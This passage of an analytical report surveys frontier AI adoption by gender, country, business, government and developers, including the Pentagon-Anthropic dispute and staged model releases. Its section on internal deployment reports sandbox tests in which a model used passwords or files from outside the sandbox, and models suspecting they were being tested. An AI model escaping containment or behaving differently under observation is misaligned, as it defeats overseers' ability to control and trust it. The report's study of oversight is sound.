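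The dropped names are a bigger problem for the claim that women are now the majority. Suppose OpenAI could classify 60% of users, and 52% of those were women. If women were 45% of the remaining users, they would be 49% of the total. Errors of this kind could explain a lead of two points over parity, but probably not a change from about 20% to 52%.

The gender balance of ChatGPT use also varies widely between countries. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) finds that users with feminine names send clearly more messages than those with masculine names in Brazil, Colombia, Poland and Namibia. Users with masculine names account for the largest share of messages in Pakistan, Bangladesh, Angola, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Mali. These findings exclude countries where OpenAI could classify fewer than half of the names.

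### Why the country rankings disagree

Microsoft estimates that 17.8% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3% in the second half of 2025. The rate was 27.5% in the Global North, broadly the richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, followed by Singapore with 63.4%, Norway with 48.6%, Ireland with 48.4% and France with 47.8%. The United States, where several of the leading developers are based, came 21st.

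Anthropic's index of Claude use per working-age person ranks countries differently. Its top five in August 2025 were Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. The table lists these five and the United States alongside Microsoft's estimates for the same half-year.

| Country | Anthropic's index, August 2025 | Microsoft's AI user share, second half of 2025 | Microsoft's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
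| Israel | 7.0 | 36.1% | 12 |
| Singapore | 4.6 | 60.9% | 2 |
| Australia | 4.1 | 36.9% | 11 |
| New Zealand | 4.1 | 40.5% | 7 |
| South Korea | 3.7 | 30.7% | 18 |
| United States | 3.6 | 28.3% | 24 |

Much of the disagreement arises because Anthropic counts conversations while Microsoft counts people. If a tenth of a country's people each have 100 conversations a month, it will score four times as high on Anthropic's index as a country where half the people each have five. Microsoft would rank the second country far above the first. The rankings also differ because Anthropic's index measures use of Claude, which is especially popular with programmers. This favours countries with a large software industry, such as Israel.

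OpenAI publishes a third ranking, by ChatGPT messages per person, and gives only each country's position. OpenAI ranked Japan 35th in the first quarter of 2026, while Microsoft ranked it 48th. Austria was 11th on OpenAI's list and 18th on Microsoft's. The lists do not cover exactly the same countries, so small differences in position mean little.

These rankings don't show where most users live. India scored only 0.27 on Anthropic's index, but OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* describes it as one of ChatGPT's largest markets by weekly users and one of the top five countries for API users. OpenAI also reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users now write mainly in a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic.

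### Internet access, income and language

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use a chatbot: electricity, a device and a connection. About 90% of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing each region's AI rate by its internet rate suggests that about 31% of internet users in the North use AI, compared with 23% in the South. The North's rate is then 1.3 times the South's, down from 1.8 times before this adjustment. The calculation is rough, because the internet figures cover people of all ages, but it suggests that access accounts for about half of the proportional difference. People who are still offline may also be poorer and less educated than internet users, so connecting them would not necessarily raise their AI use to the same level.

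Income is closely related to access. The gap between the Global North and South widens sharply among countries with a GDP per person below $20,000. Richer countries also have more schooling and more office work, so it is hard to isolate the effect of income.

Language also seems to affect how much people use AI. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for models to learn from, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. Some evidence from South Korea suggests that use rises when models get better at the local language. Microsoft reports that use there jumped after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean, and that the country's share of AI users rose by 43% between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the fastest growth of any economy.

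Japan's share rose by 34% over the same period. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4o had scored 69% in Japanese and GPT-5 scored 87%. But GPT-5 was also better in English, and Japan's government was introducing policies to promote AI. Separating these possible causes would require comparing Japan with countries where the models had not improved in the local language.

### What a country's jobs can predict

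Chatbots are more useful to an accountant than to a farmer, so the mix of jobs in a country might explain how much its people use AI. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, tested this idea. They started from the International Labour Organization's scores for how "exposed" each occupation is, which means roughly how much of its work AI could speed up. They then averaged the scores for each of 141 countries, weighting each occupation by the number of people in it:

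*National exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × that occupation's score) ÷ all workers*

In a hypothetical country where half the workers are farmers with an exposure score of 0.1 and half are clerks with a score of 0.5, national exposure is the average, 0.3. Actual values ranged from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg. Office and knowledge work makes up 61% of employment in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique, where 73% of workers are in agriculture.

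Exposure alone predicted all three companies' measures well. It accounted for 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use per person, 81% in OpenAI's ranking and 61% in Microsoft's adoption rate. A rise of 0.10 in exposure was associated with twelve times as much Claude use per person, but only about 20 percentage points more adoption on Microsoft's measure. Countries evidently differ much more in how much people use Claude than in whether they use AI at all.

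These correlations do not show that the mix of jobs causes AI use. A country's share of white-collar workers accounts for 91% of the variation in exposure, and national income for 77%. When Murugan and colleagues included both in the model, the detailed occupational exposure scores added almost nothing to its predictions of AI use. R² rose by 0.001 for OpenAI and did not change for the other two after rounding.

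The correlations also do not show who within a country uses AI. A country's exposure could be high because it has many accountants, even if students send most of the messages. Most consumer ChatGPT messages are not about work, so the strong result for OpenAI's ranking probably reflects education, income and internet access as well as jobs. The mix of jobs also cannot explain fast changes such as South Korea's 43% rise in AI use in nine months, because occupations there cannot have changed enough in that time.

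Murugan and colleagues assume that an occupation is equally exposed to AI everywhere, although a clerk in Mozambique may do very different work from a clerk in Luxembourg. They had no detailed employment data for Canada, Saudi Arabia or, most importantly, China.

### China

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in China, so their statistics leave it out. Microsoft estimates use there, but from limited data. Its list of products, which Murugan and colleagues reproduce, includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China.

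The main Chinese figures come from the China Internet Network Information Center, the official body that publishes the country's internet statistics. It reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025 and 602 million in December, or 36.5% and 42.8% of the population. If these figures are right, China has more AI users than any other country, and a higher rate of use than Microsoft reports for the United States. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the Chinese figures come from surveys and include people outside working age.

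The Chinese count is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's total for the world, which is 17.8% of roughly 5.3 billion people of working age, or about 940 million. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, few of them in China. Adding 600 million Chinese users gives 1.5 billion, before counting anyone elsewhere who uses only Gemini or Meta AI. Duplicate accounts, teenagers and pensioners explain some of the difference, and the Chinese survey may count very light use. Even so, Microsoft's estimate is probably too low.

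### Is the gap between rich and poor countries widening?

Microsoft says that the gap is widening and that adoption is growing more than twice as fast in the North as in the South. That comparison is in percentage points, with the North gaining 2.8 and the South 1.3 between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. But the South started from a much lower level, so the difference in growth is smaller when measured as a percentage of each region's starting level.

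| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Growth over the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 20% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 18% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | |
| North's rate ÷ South's rate | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | |

In the second half of 2025, AI use grew by about 8% in both regions, so the gap in percentage points widened while the ratio stayed the same. In the next quarter, it grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South, a difference too large to be due to rounding. On Microsoft's figures, the gap therefore widened by both measures, but the ratio changed only slightly and in a single quarter.

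OpenAI, by contrast, says that the gap is closing. It reports that by May 2025, ChatGPT adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. High growth rates are easier to reach from a small base, though, and they don't necessarily narrow the gap. If one country goes from 1% to 3% and another from 20% to 30%, use triples in the first and grows by only half in the second, but the gap between them widens from 19 percentage points to 27.

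OpenAI's newer evidence consists largely of changes in rank. In the first quarter of 2026, Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th. OpenAI notes that these changes reflect relative movement rather than total use. Tanzania could have risen by overtaking the countries just above it, so its new rank doesn't show whether it is any closer to Singapore.

Microsoft infers phone use from general web traffic, so it could miss fast growth in countries where people mostly use AI through phone apps. OpenAI sees that growth directly, but only for ChatGPT.

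The gap between the Global North and South could be much smaller if China's official figures are used instead of Microsoft's. By the official figures, China's usage rate rose 6.3 percentage points in the second half of 2025, compared with 1.8 for Microsoft's Global North. Nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people live in China. If Microsoft's rate for China is close to its average for the South, substituting the official rate would raise the South's rate to about 22% and cut the gap roughly in half. The gap would also have narrowed slightly in late 2025 instead of widening. Rates in the poorest countries would not change, since the whole improvement would come from China.

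Microsoft's figures imply that about seven in ten of the world's AI users live in the Global South, which also gained roughly two of every three new users in early 2026. People there are still much less likely to use AI than people in the Global North, but there are many more of them. Microsoft's regional and world averages imply that only about a fifth of the people it covers live in the North.

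## Which businesses use frontier AI, and what work do they give it?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI. The most detailed evidence on which businesses use it, and for what, comes from OpenAI's own records. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT that employers buy and manage for their staff.

### The ChatGPT Enterprise study

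The study covers organisations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026. For each organisation, it has weekly counts of users, messages sent and tokens the models produced in reply.

To find out who sent the messages, the researchers selected 1,764 organisations for which they knew the industry and at least some users' job titles. They examined 17.4 million messages sent six months after each organisation had adopted the product. For 973 of these organisations, a program also sorted 8.7 million messages into 60 kinds of work. Separately, the researchers linked a sample of customers to the financial data of US public companies, and compared 417 of these companies with 11,784 that had no matching account.

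Three of the five authors work for OpenAI, which paid the other two, from Columbia and the Wharton School, as contractors. Outsiders cannot check the account records. The study includes only a random sample of the public companies that the researchers could match, because the full list would have revealed commercially sensitive information about OpenAI.

Output tokens grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and about fourfold among organisations that already had the product in June. Those organisations therefore accounted for about half of the total increase, and new customers for the rest. An adoption survey would miss the growth from existing customers, because it would count each of them once in both months.

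Tokens are an imperfect measure of work, because a model that writes longer answers would raise the token count even if employees asked no more questions. Token use accelerated in early 2026 among all groups of customers at once, regardless of when they had joined, which suggests a common cause such as a change in the product.

### Which companies buy it

Adopters are much larger than other US public companies, as the 2024 medians show.

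| Median in 2024 | Adopters | Other public companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,275 million | $210 million | 10.9 |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 | 6.9 |
| Market value | $4,997 million | $316 million | 15.8 |
| Research and development | $113 million | $9.9 million | 11.4 |

The ratio for research spending is close to the ratio for revenue, so most of that difference probably reflects size. But when Chatterji and colleagues held size and industry constant, companies with more accumulated research spending per employee were still somewhat more likely to adopt. They found a stronger link with past spending on sales and administration, which economists use as a rough measure of investment in how a company is organised. When they dropped technology and research-heavy industries, that stronger link was no longer statistically significant, but the link with research spending was significant.

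Companies in the top quarter by revenue were 6.9 percentage points more likely to adopt AI in a given year than the rest, and those in the top 5% were 9.8 points more likely. The true differences are probably larger, because the study includes only some adopters but nearly all non-adopters.

Large companies are more likely to buy the product, but among adopters, those with more staff had fewer weekly users and messages per employee. A company with 50,000 employees may therefore count as an adopter even if only a small part of its workforce has tried the product.

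The "non-adopters" in the comparison group may still use Claude or Gemini, or their staff may have personal ChatGPT accounts. If large companies are also the most likely to buy from OpenAI's rivals, the real difference in size between companies that use AI and those that don't is greater than the table shows.

### Which employees use it, and for what

Early-career staff and trainees were the heaviest users, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same firm. Managers and executives sent fewer than average. But at the average firm, early-career staff made up only 7% of active users, compared with 24% for managers and directors and 10% for executives.

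These shares are not adoption rates, because the researchers did not know how many people in each role a firm employed. If trainees are 7% of users, they are more likely than their colleagues to use ChatGPT if they make up 5% of the staff, but less likely if they make up 15%. Many users also had no usable job title. The shares also give more weight to a trainee who asks twenty short questions than to a director who asks for one analysis of a takeover.

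Both technical and non-technical staff used ChatGPT. Engineers and other technical workers made up about 11% of active users at the average firm, executives and founders 9%, and finance and marketing staff about 5% each. In a typical week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or technical text with ChatGPT, and nearly half did technical work such as programming. Employees in finance and insurance were more likely than others to ask about money or tax at least once in the week. The mix of messages was similar across industries, however, and writing, technical work and communication were the most common uses in all of them.

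The study does not record what employees did with the answers. An employee may have sent a contract summary straight to a client, or found it useless and started again.

### Firm size and industry in surveys

Surveys cover the small firms and rival products missing from OpenAI's records, and they also find more AI use in larger firms. US Census figures for the winter of 2025–26 imply that firms that used AI were, on average, about twice as large as firms that did not.

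Industry makes a bigger difference. In August 2025, one in four US businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI to produce goods or services. That was roughly ten times the rate in hotels and restaurants, according to Appel and colleagues. The Census Bureau was still asking its older, narrower question then, so these rates are out of date, but the wording is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

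*From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 recent studies of AI in firms, many of them European, and likewise concludes that the firms using AI are mostly large, young and already digitalised. In Denmark, firms with many science-trained employees tend to use older kinds of AI such as machine learning, while firms with university graduates from other fields tend to use generative AI.

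The EU's headline rate of business AI use combines eight technologies. A factory that uses cameras to find faulty parts and a law firm that drafts letters with a chatbot both count, though only the law firm is likely to be using a frontier model.

### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic's usage data contain less information about who the customers are, but more about how they divide the work with the model. Anthropic calls a conversation "automation" if the user hands Claude a task to complete, either in a single instruction or with corrections along the way. It calls a conversation "augmentation" if the user asks for an explanation, develops a piece of work jointly with Claude or asks for comments on something already written. For example, telling Claude to answer a customer's complaint is automation, while asking it to check an employee's draft reply is augmentation.

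In August 2025, Appel and colleagues classified 77% of Anthropic's API traffic as automation and 12% as augmentation. In Anthropic's chat product, the two were about even. The API split is different because a company's software supplies the information, Claude does the task, and the answer goes to a user or into another program.

About 44% of this API traffic involved tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs. Another 4.7% went to marketing materials and 1.9% to processing business and recruitment data. The last category may include work that affects job applicants who never see the model's output.

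The label describes only the exchange with the model. In the insurance example, the software firm's program sends Claude a file and receives a recommendation. This would count as automation whether a claims handler reads the recommendation and makes the decision, or the program turns the recommendation into a letter and posts it to the tenant. The 77% therefore does not mean that businesses had removed people from three-quarters of these tasks.

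Automation also differs from autonomy, which is how much the model decides for itself. Anthropic (2026) gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French. The user hands over the whole task, but the original text leaves Claude little to decide. Anthropic now measures autonomy separately, on a scale from 1 to 5.

### What changed in 2026

Anthropic's first report of 2026 used data from November 2025. Augmentation was again more common than automation in chat, at 52% to 45%, but about three-quarters of API traffic was still automation. Office and administrative work, such as sorting emails, processing invoices and scheduling meetings, had grown from roughly a tenth of API traffic to 13%.

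In the same report, Claude rated 49% of API tasks as successful, against 67% in chat. It assessed each API request and its answer in isolation, so a poor first answer would probably count as a failure even if the next one fixed it.

According to Anthropic (2026), the automation share of API traffic had fallen sharply by February 2026, while the augmentation share had risen only slightly. This implies that more requests fitted neither category. The programming agent Claude Code had become a large part of the sampled traffic by then, and it divides a job into many small requests that the classifier labels one by one. The fall in automation may therefore reflect how the agent works more than any change in how businesses use it, such as a return to closer collaboration.

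The shares of API traffic for sales outreach and automated trading each at least doubled in those three months. Sales outreach includes researching potential customers and drafting emails to them. In automated trading, Claude monitors markets and proposes investments.

Anthropic changed its methods in the June report because sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks that an agent carries out alone. On a five-point scale, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same kinds of task, and the rest from their asking for different things. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same model, so product design also affects how much the model decides.

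Anthropic found that the share of agent sessions spent fixing faulty code fell by nearly half over seven months, while people increasingly used agents to run software, analyse data and write documents. According to Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations use agents for work with several stages, and 16% use them across departments or for whole processes. Anthropic sells such agents, so it has an interest in showing that they are common.

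Interviews give a better idea of how much checking people still do. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews that the company's economists held at 58 US companies, all Anthropic customers, and covers about 300 uses. The companies do not represent American business as a whole. Inc. Russia reports that 55% of the uses increased the amount or quality of work, while 19% brought no clear benefit. In about a quarter of the cases with no clear benefit, checking the output took up the time that the model saved.

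One of these companies had hoped that AI would let it hire 90% fewer people than planned to process applications. But employees still spent more than ten minutes checking some applications, when two minutes should have been enough. The company didn't get the savings it had hoped for, though an applicant might prefer the longer check. Usage data would show the same automated request whether the check took two minutes or ten.

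### Why adoption says little about risk

A business survey counts two firms that buy the same assistant in the same way, as one user each, even if they give it very different work. One firm might use it to draft emails that employees read before sending, so an error may cause some embarrassment. The other might use it to decide insurance claims, with staff looking only at the claims it leaves undecided, so an error may leave a family without the money to repair its home.

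Castellacci argues that much of this difficulty comes from classifying whole firms. A single firm may have a chatbot, a fraud detector and a camera system, so there is no clear answer to whether it bought or built its AI. Castellacci proposes classifying each application instead, meaning one technology used for one purpose in one part of the business. The basic version of the typology classifies applications by who developed the system and whether anyone in the market already uses AI in that way.

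| Type | Who develops the AI | New to the market? | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | An outside supplier | No | A law firm subscribes to a tool that flags unusual contract clauses |
| Co-invention | An outside supplier | Yes | An insurance broker assembles commercial language models into a claims-sorting service |
| Internalisation | The organisation itself | No | A grocery chain builds its own recommendation engine to keep its customer data private |
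| AI innovation | The organisation itself | Yes | A maritime software firm trains a model on data from ships' sensors |

The full typology also classifies applications by purpose (saving costs, serving customers or finding new ideas) and by the kind of AI they use (analytical, perceptual or generative). Together, the four criteria produce 36 types. Only four of the 44 studies that Castellacci reviewed recorded the application's purpose.

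In French data, firms that developed their own AI were more productive, even after researchers accounted for the kinds of firm that choose to do so. The advantage of firms that bought AI disappeared after this adjustment. Adoption rates count both groups together, so they don't show this difference.

Castellacci's typology is more informative than a yes-or-no question about AI use, but neither measures risk. The typology is designed to explain costs and innovation. A firm that uses a bought assistant to draft emails and one that uses it to decide claims would both count as adopting generative AI to save costs, because Castellacci classes better internal decisions, such as risk scoring, as efficiency. To distinguish the two firms, we would also need to know at least what happens to someone if the output is wrong, and whether anyone with the time and authority to correct it checks it first.

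How much a firm uses AI is a poor measure of how much harm the AI's mistakes could do. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those about statistical assistants' tasks. Checking whether two medicines are safe together takes only a short question and a short answer, but a mistake in that answer could be dangerous. A firm that generates thousands of pages of advertising may use far more tokens without putting anyone at risk.

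### Integrators

Many businesses reach frontier models through other companies' software. Castellacci describes how the consultancy KPMG bought an AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software, and connected it to 200,000 pages of KPMG's records on past software migrations. According to the World Economic Forum, which collected the case, coding errors fell by half and consultants saved about 90 minutes a day. Consultants don't need to know which company trained the model behind the assistant, and Castellacci's account doesn't name one.

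Chains like this hide many users from the developer. Suppose the software firm in the insurance example sells its claims assistant to 300 insurers, each with 50 claims handlers. That makes 300 deployers and 15,000 end users, but if the firm buys its model directly from Anthropic, they appear in Anthropic's accounts as one customer. Published data on API traffic do not show how much of it comes from integrators either, because they describe the task and not who receives the answer.

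Integrators also make the ChatGPT Enterprise study harder to interpret. The study does not cover use through the API, so one of those 300 insurers could use an assistant that runs on an OpenAI model all day and still count as a non-adopter. A business survey might count the insurer as a user, but it would not show whose model the insurer used.

The insurer may be using more than one model. An integrator can send routine letters to a cheap model and disputed claims to an expensive one. It can also use models from more than one developer, as many of the companies Anthropic interviewed do. Anthropic found that API customers match the model to the task more closely than chat users do. The share of requests that go to Opus, then Anthropic's most capable class of model, rises by 2.8 percentage points in the API and 1.5 in chat for every extra $10 an hour that a human worker would earn for the task.

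Integrators have good reason to keep changing models. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports from the same interviews that much of the AI software that companies had bought from outside suppliers was out of date within months, because newer models had overtaken it. Replacing the model keeps a supplier's product competitive, but its customers may not learn of the change unless the contract requires notice.

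Some companies now use AI to build their own internal tools. The people Anthropic interviewed described 100 of them. Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds* reports that 80 automated manual work and 20 replaced software from a supplier. If a tool needs a model to run, the company has to choose one and arrange access to it, so it knows which model it is using. But a tool that Claude helped to write does not necessarily use Claude when it runs, and some of these tools may be ordinary software.

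## How do governments, and the developers themselves, use frontier AI?

Governments and AI developers also use frontier AI, but they have powers that other users, such as insurers and students, lack. A government can keep its own use secret and can stop a company from serving other people. A developer's staff can work with a model before anyone outside the company knows it exists.

### What official inventories show

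US federal agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. The consolidated inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies, over twice as many as the year before. The total is a poor measure of frontier AI use because one entry may be a chatbot for a whole department and another an older machine-learning program that sorts medical scans. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to list their uses.

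In Britain, central government departments must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that strongly influences decisions about people or deals directly with the public. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that only 33 records had appeared. The low number probably reflects slow reporting more than limited use of such tools.

### How US agencies buy access

In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole US government, announced that all three branches could have Claude for $1 (GSA, 2025). Josh Gruenbaum, the official in charge of federal procurement, expected the price to speed up adoption (quoted in PYMNTS). Analysts thought such offers could also win AI companies goodwill while Washington considered how to regulate them.

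At that price, spending records show almost nothing about use. In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Laurie Harris and Clare Cho of the US Congress's research service found only one federal contract with Anthropic on the government's public spending website, a State Department award of $18,960. Yet their report describes Claude models in use across the Defense Department and national security agencies. An agency that gets Claude through a cloud company or an integrator would appear in the records as that company's customer.

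### Military and intelligence use

Since no inventory covers military use, the public record consists mostly of contracts, court cases and press reports. According to Harris and Cho, the military and intelligence agencies have reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites reports that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, and that Anthropic then asked the Pentagon how its models were being used. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) relays a CNBC report that Claude also supported US operations in the Iran war.

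These accounts name operations but do not describe what Claude did in them. Summarising reports and proposing a target would both count as "support", although a mistake in proposing a target could kill someone. Some governments also covertly use commercial models for influence campaigns abroad.

In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the developer of Grok. By May 2026 the department had agreed to use models and services from Google, xAI and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the May agreements covered "lawful operational use". OpenAI had signed a separate contract for classified systems at the end of February, a day after the government turned against Anthropic. Harris and Cho cite reports that some users deleted ChatGPT in protest. Anthropic is now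 shut out of the department's systems.

### The dispute over permitted uses

The department, which now also calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for two exceptions: fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable to control them, and mass surveillance of Americans.

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, describes much wider restrictions than Anthropic does. In a November interview quoted by Freedom Bunker, he complained that Anthropic's terms of service rule out weapons development and battlefield management, which are routine work for many defence contractors. They may be describing different documents, since Anthropic's account concerns the exceptions it requested in contract talks.

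On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave those that relied on it, such as the Defense Department, six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Treasury, State and Health departments confirmed they had complied, according to the law firm Goodwin (2026). GSA removed Claude from its government-wide contracts and from USAi.gov, its AI site for federal agencies, then restored it after a federal judge in California blocked the president's order in March.

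The department had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the courts ruled differently on each. In August the California judge permanently struck down one designation, partly because it punished Anthropic for its public statements. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was running. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send out updates, which is also true of almost every developer that sells to the government.

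Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products off its systems, and contractors that rely on Claude for government work face legal risk. When asked in November whether the Pentagon still used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for war activities or its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses.

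### Developers as users of their own models

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, in its own work. Its programmers use the models to write and test code, and its researchers use them to run experiments, some of which help build the next model.

Companies publish figures on their own use of AI, but they measure it differently. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2025 that well over 30% of the company's new code involved AI suggestions that programmers had accepted. In a survey that August, Anthropic's engineers and researchers estimated that they used Claude in about 60% of their work. Google's figure measures code, while Anthropic's measures how often staff use the model. Neither measures the share of work that AI does alone. A model that writes 90% of a program's lines has done less than 90% of the job if an engineer spent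 two days deciding what the program should do and checking the result.

Both figures predate the current generation of agents. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes engineers using the new models before release to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* describes one case in which the model helped move a critical production service to another programming language, after which the service started about 26 times faster. In another case, more than 1,000 agents helped build a working operating system in eight days. A company picks such examples to advertise a product, so they show what is possible inside the company rather than what is typical.

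A model can do this kind of work as soon as it is trained, whereas a public release also requires safeguards, enough computers to serve customers and a decision about timing. Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before releasing the model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A developer may also want to keep a new ability from its competitors. Internal use does not count as deployment under California's SB 53, and usage statistics for a public product would not reveal it.

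### Does internal use need outside oversight?

Much of the case for oversight rests on what an internal model can access. A customer's chatbot can read the customer's files, but a model used inside the company that developed it may have access to the company's code, its computers and the training of the model's successor, so an unnoticed fault could spread to later models. Employees may also use a version without the public version's safeguards. And if AI speeds up research, a company could move well ahead of what regulators believe is possible before it releases anything.

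Some test results support this concern. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to restrict what a program can access. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5, released in June, used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox, and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping it, so the model would not escape in 39% of ordinary jobs. But an engineer who gives an agent a nearly impossible task inside the company creates similar conditions.

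Developers reply that they test and contain the models they use. Mythos 5.2 left the sandbox in only 3.1% of the same scenarios, and Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low. It monitors its models during training and reviews transcripts of internal use. The UK government's AI Security Institute and two outside organisations, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before release. A developer can also watch its own staff more closely than it can watch millions of customers, and can switch off an internal agent without breaking a contract.

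This reply shows more convincingly that the developer looks for problems than that anyone else can check. Staff may still start using a model before its pre-release tests. Both new models' outputs also included suspicions of being tested more often than those of any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Requiring developers to tell a regulator when staff begin using an unusually capable model would partly address the lack of outside checks without delaying research. Checking whether the containment works would require more, such as letting outside inspectors see the internal transcripts.

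### One model, two products

Developers can give a model to selected outsiders without releasing it to the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 9 June it released the next version in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems, and Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a release.

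Anthropic kept this arrangement for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Suppose a hospital's security engineer finds a flaw in the patient database and asks Fable 5.2 for code that exploits it, to prove it is serious. A classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors the exchange, blocks the request. In Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Most biology research requests go to Claude Opus 5 in the same way. API customers have to set up the switch themselves. If the hospital has been accepted into Anthropic's verification programme for cybersecurity, the engineer can put the same request to Mythos 5.2. A separate programme covers the life sciences.

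The classifiers are designed to block many harmless requests, because a request that looks only slightly suspicious may be part of an attack. In early tests Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic considers the new safeguards just as robust.

Companies with a Claude Enterprise contract can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the cybersecurity programme. They get access through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for flaws. Anthropic limits what the model does in that product rather than vetting each customer.

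Staged access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool. But it lets Anthropic decide which laboratories and security teams are legitimate. It also depends on the classifiers, because anyone who found a general way around them would get something close to Mythos for the price of Fable.

### Early access for the US government

Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports that by May the White House was moving back towards Anthropic, which the Pentagon was fighting, because the company's models were too powerful to ignore. The White House order of 2 June then set out a voluntary way for the government to see such models early.

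A developer can ask whether a model it is still developing counts as a "covered frontier model" under the National Security Agency's classified test. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before any other outside partner gets it. The developer and the government then choose together which trusted partners get access next, to protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models.

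The 30 days count back from the first planned release to partners, not from first use by the developer's own staff. An internal model with no release date therefore falls outside the early-access period, but its developer may still choose to discuss it with the government.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The British institute's tests of Anthropic's November models suggest that at least some sharing continues.

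### The withdrawal of June 2026

Ten days after the order, the government used a compulsory power instead. On 12 June, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier.

The directive relied on export controls, the rules that restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that under them, giving a foreigner in the United States access counts as an export to that person's home country. So the ban covered a Canadian engineer in Texas as well as a bank in Paris, and it also covered internal use by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the directive did not mention.

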